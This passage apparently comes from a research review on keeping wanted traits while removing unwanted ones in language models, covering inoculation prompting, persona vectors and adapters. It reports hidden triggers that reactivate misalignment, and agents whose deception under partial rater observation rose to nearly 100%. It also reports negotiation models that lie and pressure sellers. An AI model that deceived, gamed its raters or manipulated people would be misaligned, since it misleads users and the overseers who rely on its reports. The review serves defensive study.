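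Inoculation prompts can become cues too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on innocuous details that match Hitler's biography, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction at test time, nine of the ten models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led the models to call themselves Hitler at a substantial rate.

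An inoculated insecure-code model even became misaligned when its prompt described it as a truth-seeking AI. A furniture company that inoculated its model against lying could therefore make it lie by telling it to be honest.

The danger is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid's group reported that inoculation removed 75% to 90% of the misalignment that came from cheating in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. Inoculation is worth using, but developers still have to test the model with prompts like those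 in training.

Quick recoveries from emergent misalignment also need to be checked for artifacts in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, much as OpenAI's insecure-code model did after 120. In the paper's experiments, this effect came largely from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

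### Persona vectors and removable weights

A developer can also supply the bad trait through the network's activations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in those activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To extract one, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then takes the difference in average activations.

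Mukherjee and colleagues note that shifts along such a direction can predict how fine-tuning will change behaviour. This offers a way to flag risky data before training. For each example, the developer can calculate

score = v · (h_data − h_own)

where *v* is the persona vector, h_data is the model's average activation on the reply in the dataset, and h_own is its average activation on the reply it would have written itself. A high score means that the example would pull the model towards the trait. The furniture company could use this to find chats that are unusually flattering even if every statement in them is true. But it would need a vector for each failing it wanted to find, so the method has the same blind spot as inoculation prompting.

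The vector can also help during training. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations while the model learns, then removes the vector before the model is used. If the vector already makes the model flatter people, for example, the weights don't have to change as much to fit flattering data. The more obvious approach, removing the trait during training, has drawbacks. When Nadaf removed the reckless-writer directions, the model also failed to learn the behaviour in its data, and Riché and colleagues found that a related removal method was worse on average than preventative steering.

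Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a removable set of weights, called an inoculation adapter. They first train the adapter on examples of the bad trait alone. They then attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Finally, they discard the first adapter. Removing the source of the bad trait should leave less for a prompt to reactivate, and they found no new hidden triggers in the three set-ups they checked. In one of these, the wanted trait was advertising products and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment from reckless sports advice.

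The basic adapter suppressed bad traits more strongly than inoculation prompting or preventative steering, but kept less of the wanted trait. A version that learned when to switch the adapter off kept more of the wanted trait but allowed some hidden triggers to work again. The averages over nine set-ups have wide margins of error, so it isn't clear how much better the adapters are. But they were the only methods that even partly suppressed sycophancy in a model without chat training.

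### Keeping the social skill

All of these experiments show that traits a model learns together can be at least partly separated. But French and misalignment, or capitals and Spanish, have no natural connection. Persuasion and manipulation should be harder to separate because they draw on the same knowledge of people.

The closest attempt is by Wichers and colleagues, who trained a model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, choosing replies that were both persuasive and abusive. When the training prompts asked for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply, the finished model was less abusive and slightly more persuasive than one trained without the request. This is encouraging, but another language model rated how persuasive the replies were, and it may simply have given politer ones higher scores. Abuse is also a poor stand-in for manipulation,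 because insults are easy to notice and rarely help an argument, while a well-chosen lie can persuade people without their noticing it.

Deceit has been easier to remove from tasks that don't depend on persuading anyone. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents for role-play, online shopping and search, where the rater sees only part of what an agent does. Ordinary reward training raised the rate of deception to nearly 100%, because hidden shortcuts earned good ratings. The paper's alternative brought it close to zero while improving actual task performance. In role-play, the honest agent always admitted its mistakes and got lower ratings for doing so. A company that judged its sales model by customer ratings alone might therefore reject the honest version.

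Training models to negotiate using rewards has so far tended to teach hard tactics along with the skill. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with a budget of $56 for a $70 product opened at $50 before training and soon offered its whole budget. After training, it opened at $10, rose slowly to $30 and put psychological pressure on the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models that bargained more profitably also deceived more, and that reward training increased both, even though deceit was not specifically rewarded.

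That correlation doesn't show that the lies earned the money. In the same bargaining experiments, the better-informed side's false claims weren't believable enough to move the price, and the trained agents gained through extreme offers made in bland language. *PieArena* (2026) reports that, across 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in a deal, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the gains about 3.2 percentage points larger. For a typical difference in lying, the increase was about 1.9 points. If the lies caused the gain, an honest negotiator would give up only a little, and these figures leave out any customers who later discover the lie and don't come back.

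Telling a capable agent to be honest may not be enough. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in a conflict between being honest, keeping a secret and getting the task they wanted. Of 100 agents given an extra paragraph asking for honesty, 28 made false claims and 38 misdirected the others without stating anything false. Without the paragraph, the figures were 30 and 34. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

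None of these studies trained a negotiator to keep its skill but lose its deceit. The furniture company could run that experiment. It would mark the invented deadlines and false stock claims in its sales chats, then train three models: one on the unchanged chats, one on the same chats with a prompt that asks for those tricks, and one on chats with the tricks edited out. Real customers would talk to all three, and the company would count false statements, sales, returns and complaints, both under its normal prompt and under prompts that resemble the training data. If either of the last two models stayed honest under every prompt and sold nearly as well as the first, the sales skill wouldn't have depended on the manipulation. If sales fell only where the lies disappeared, the company could use the drop to measure how much the lies had added to sales.
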